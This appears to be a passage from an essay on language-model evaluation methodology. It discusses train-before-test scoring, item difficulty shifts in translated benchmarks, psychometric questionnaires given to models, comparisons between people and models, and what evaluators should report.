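The second stage can raise accuracy without teaching the model anything new. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of its tries and gives many different wrong answers in the rest. The right answer wins the vote, and training can then raise its share from 40% towards 100%. If the most common answer is wrong, training makes the model worse on that question. The score after practice is therefore closer to the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. That share is reasonable to measure, but it differs from the accuracy of a single answer, and the gain comes from consistency as well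 as familiarity.

The vote can also fail if the model doesn't understand the task. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage for one small model on a test of clinical diagnosis, it diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25%. With both stages, Google's Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9% to 42.3%, and MedGemma-3-4B from 69.4% to 86%.

### Potential and the model as released

The main objection to train-before-test is that training changes the model, so the score no longer describes the model that people will use. A hospital that plans to use a model without further training needs to know how well it already follows the hospital's format. If one model can follow the format now and another would need a week of fine-tuning, that difference matters to the hospital, however well both could perform after the same training.

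Zhang and colleagues accept this distinction. They say train-before-test measures a model's "potential" and ordinary testing remains useful for judging whether a model is ready to use. A company that will fine-tune whichever model it picks is better off comparing potential, because the model that scores highest as released may not be the best after fine-tuning.

Practice can also cause a problem when the test is supposed to measure what a model already knows. Practice on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches some mathematics as well as the format of the test. If two models then get the same score, they may have known the same amount from the start, or the weaker one may have caught up during practice. Wang and Heckel's method reduces this risk because it supplies only one right answer. Another option is to keep the practice short and check that it doesn't help models on questions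 whose answers they couldn't already know.

Even then, evaluators have to decide what counts as familiarity. Knowing to answer with a letter from A to D is clearly a matter of format. A model can also learn from fine-tuning to work through a problem in steps and check the result, but many people would call that part of mathematical reasoning. If so, the 27-point gap reflected a real difference between the released models, though a little practice could remove it.

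Another limit is that train-before-test requires access to the model's parameters or a service that will fine-tune it. The experiments described here used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they don't show how much task familiarity affects comparisons between the strongest commercial models.

### The same test in several languages

A translated test may not measure the same thing as the original. A translated mathematics problem needs the same arithmetic, but an ambiguous phrase or an unusual word can make it harder. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) studied this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* by giving two translated benchmarks to just over 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. MGSM has 250 problems from GSM8K in each of 11 languages, and their version of Global MMLU has 400 questions in each of seven languages.

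Most models do worse in Swahili than in English, so a drop in accuracy on one item doesn't show that the item itself has changed. To separate the overall effect of the language from its effect on each item, Dhar and colleagues estimated the items' difficulties separately in each language, then picked the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They used these "anchor" items to put the difficulties on a common scale.

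Suppose the anchors are 0.8 units harder in Swahili than in English and another item is 2.3 units harder. That item is 1.5 units harder than the change of language would explain. After allowing for its weaker Swahili, a model with a 50% chance of answering that item correctly in English would have an 18% chance in Swahili.

On average across languages, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested Global MMLU items differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. Some were harder than expected and others easier. Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU (69%) and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM (63%). For the affected items on both benchmarks, the typical shift was equivalent to about 38 percentage points in the chance of a right answer.

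These percentages exclude the anchors. If none of the anchors had changed, the shares of all items would be about 36% and 24%. Dhar and colleagues chose as anchors the items that were most stable in the same data, so they assume that these items show the true effect of the language. If translation made the anchors harder for reasons unrelated to mathematics, the added difficulty would appear as weaker ability in the language.

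If an item becomes harder in Swahili for every model, the order of models in Swahili may stay the same, but a comparison of one model's Swahili and English scores will partly reflect the translation. Dhar and colleagues found that the order of models often stayed similar. When they used item difficulties from one language to select half of the items, the ranking of models on those items in another language had a median correlation of 0.949 with the full MGSM ranking and 0.877 with the full Global MMLU ranking.

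An item's slope, which measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, was much less consistent across languages than its difficulty. On MGSM, agreement between languages was 0.185 for slopes and 0.526 for difficulties, on a scale where 1 means that all languages put the items in the same order. Items chosen for a short multilingual test because they are the most informative in English may therefore be much less informative in other languages.

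Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing the affected items, which makes sense when the translation is at fault. But a history question may also be harder in Swahili because models were trained on less Swahili text about the subject, and removing it would then hide a gap in knowledge. A fluent speaker can help distinguish the two cases by checking whether the translation is as clear as the original.

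### People and models

The same problem is worse in comparisons between people and models. On HANS, the word-overlap test, crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the right answer was "entailment", while BERT almost always answered "entailment". Changing the proportion of entailment items would hardly affect people's average score, but it could move BERT's from near zero to near 100%. The size of the gap between people and BERT therefore depends partly on that proportion.

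The problem is worse when an evaluator uses a test that psychologists developed for people. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests made specifically for AI, identifies two mismatches, one in the population and one in the construct. First, test designers estimate each item's difficulty and loading from a sample of people, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and these estimates may be wrong for models. Second, a trait that describes how people differ may not describe how models differ. A model's score may therefore not predict what the same score predicts for a person.

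Most of the direct evidence comes from personality questionnaires. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave two questionnaires to people and to three language models and compared how the answers grouped together. They concluded that the questionnaires don't validly measure similar traits in models, and that the traits may not exist in models. The review *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) also cites studies in which models' answers didn't form the groups found in people. It reports more success in analysing the values that models expressed in free text, which largely matched a standard theory of human values.

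In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) extended this work to 50 models and 45 questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, values and well-being. They showed the models one statement at a time and asked for a number on the questionnaire's scale. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation in questionnaire scores between models, and its correlation with 32 of the 45 scores was stronger than 0.5.

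If the questionnaires measured 45 different traits, one component would be unlikely to explain so much. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that this component partly reflects how readily a model agrees with statements about having feelings and bodily experiences. Models differed less on many of these statements when the prompt told them to answer as a typical human. Socially desirable answers also played a part. However, six properties of the statements, rated by people, explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly the statements were linked to the component.

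A model may therefore score high on empathy because it is willing to say it has feelings. The questionnaire may still be useful for comparing models, but this needs separate evidence, because a long record of successful use with people can't show that it works for models.

These results don't carry over directly to tests of knowledge, which have right answers. If a person and a model both name the capital of Kenya, both are right, however they produced the answer. Wider conclusions from the total score are harder to justify. Examiners can treat a medical student's written score as a sign of wider competence because a student who passes has usually also learned to talk to patients and notice when something is missing from the record, but a model can pass without those skills.

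Familiarity with a test also affects comparisons. Two of the models that Wang and Heckel studied performed about as well as doctors after practice on the clinical test, although they had done much worse when tested directly. The score after practice is the relevant one if a hospital would give a model similar practice before using it, but not if the claim is that the released model matches doctors.

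### What evaluators need to report

Readers can judge a comparison between models only if the evaluator reports enough detail to show what, besides the models' knowledge, could have caused the difference in scores. Which details are needed depends on the comparison.

| Comparison | What to report |
|---|---|
| Two models with similar scores | Right and wrong answers for each item, scores for each type of item and right answer, and how often the order changes when the mix of items changes |
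| Models with different training | Scores as released and after equal practice, with the practice data, amount of training and grading method |
| One model in several languages | Who checked the translations, which items changed in difficulty, and which anchors the evaluator used to find them |
| Models and people | Who the people were, what help and preparation each side had, scores for each type of item, and evidence that the score means the same for both |

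Outside evaluators can't supply all of this, because developers control the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that most models had no public figures for the overlap between their training and test data, and argued in *Position* that developers should publish them. Such figures would help evaluators account for contamination but not for task familiarity. A developer could train a model on 100,000 questions in the same format as a benchmark and still truthfully report that none of the benchmark's own questions were in the training data.
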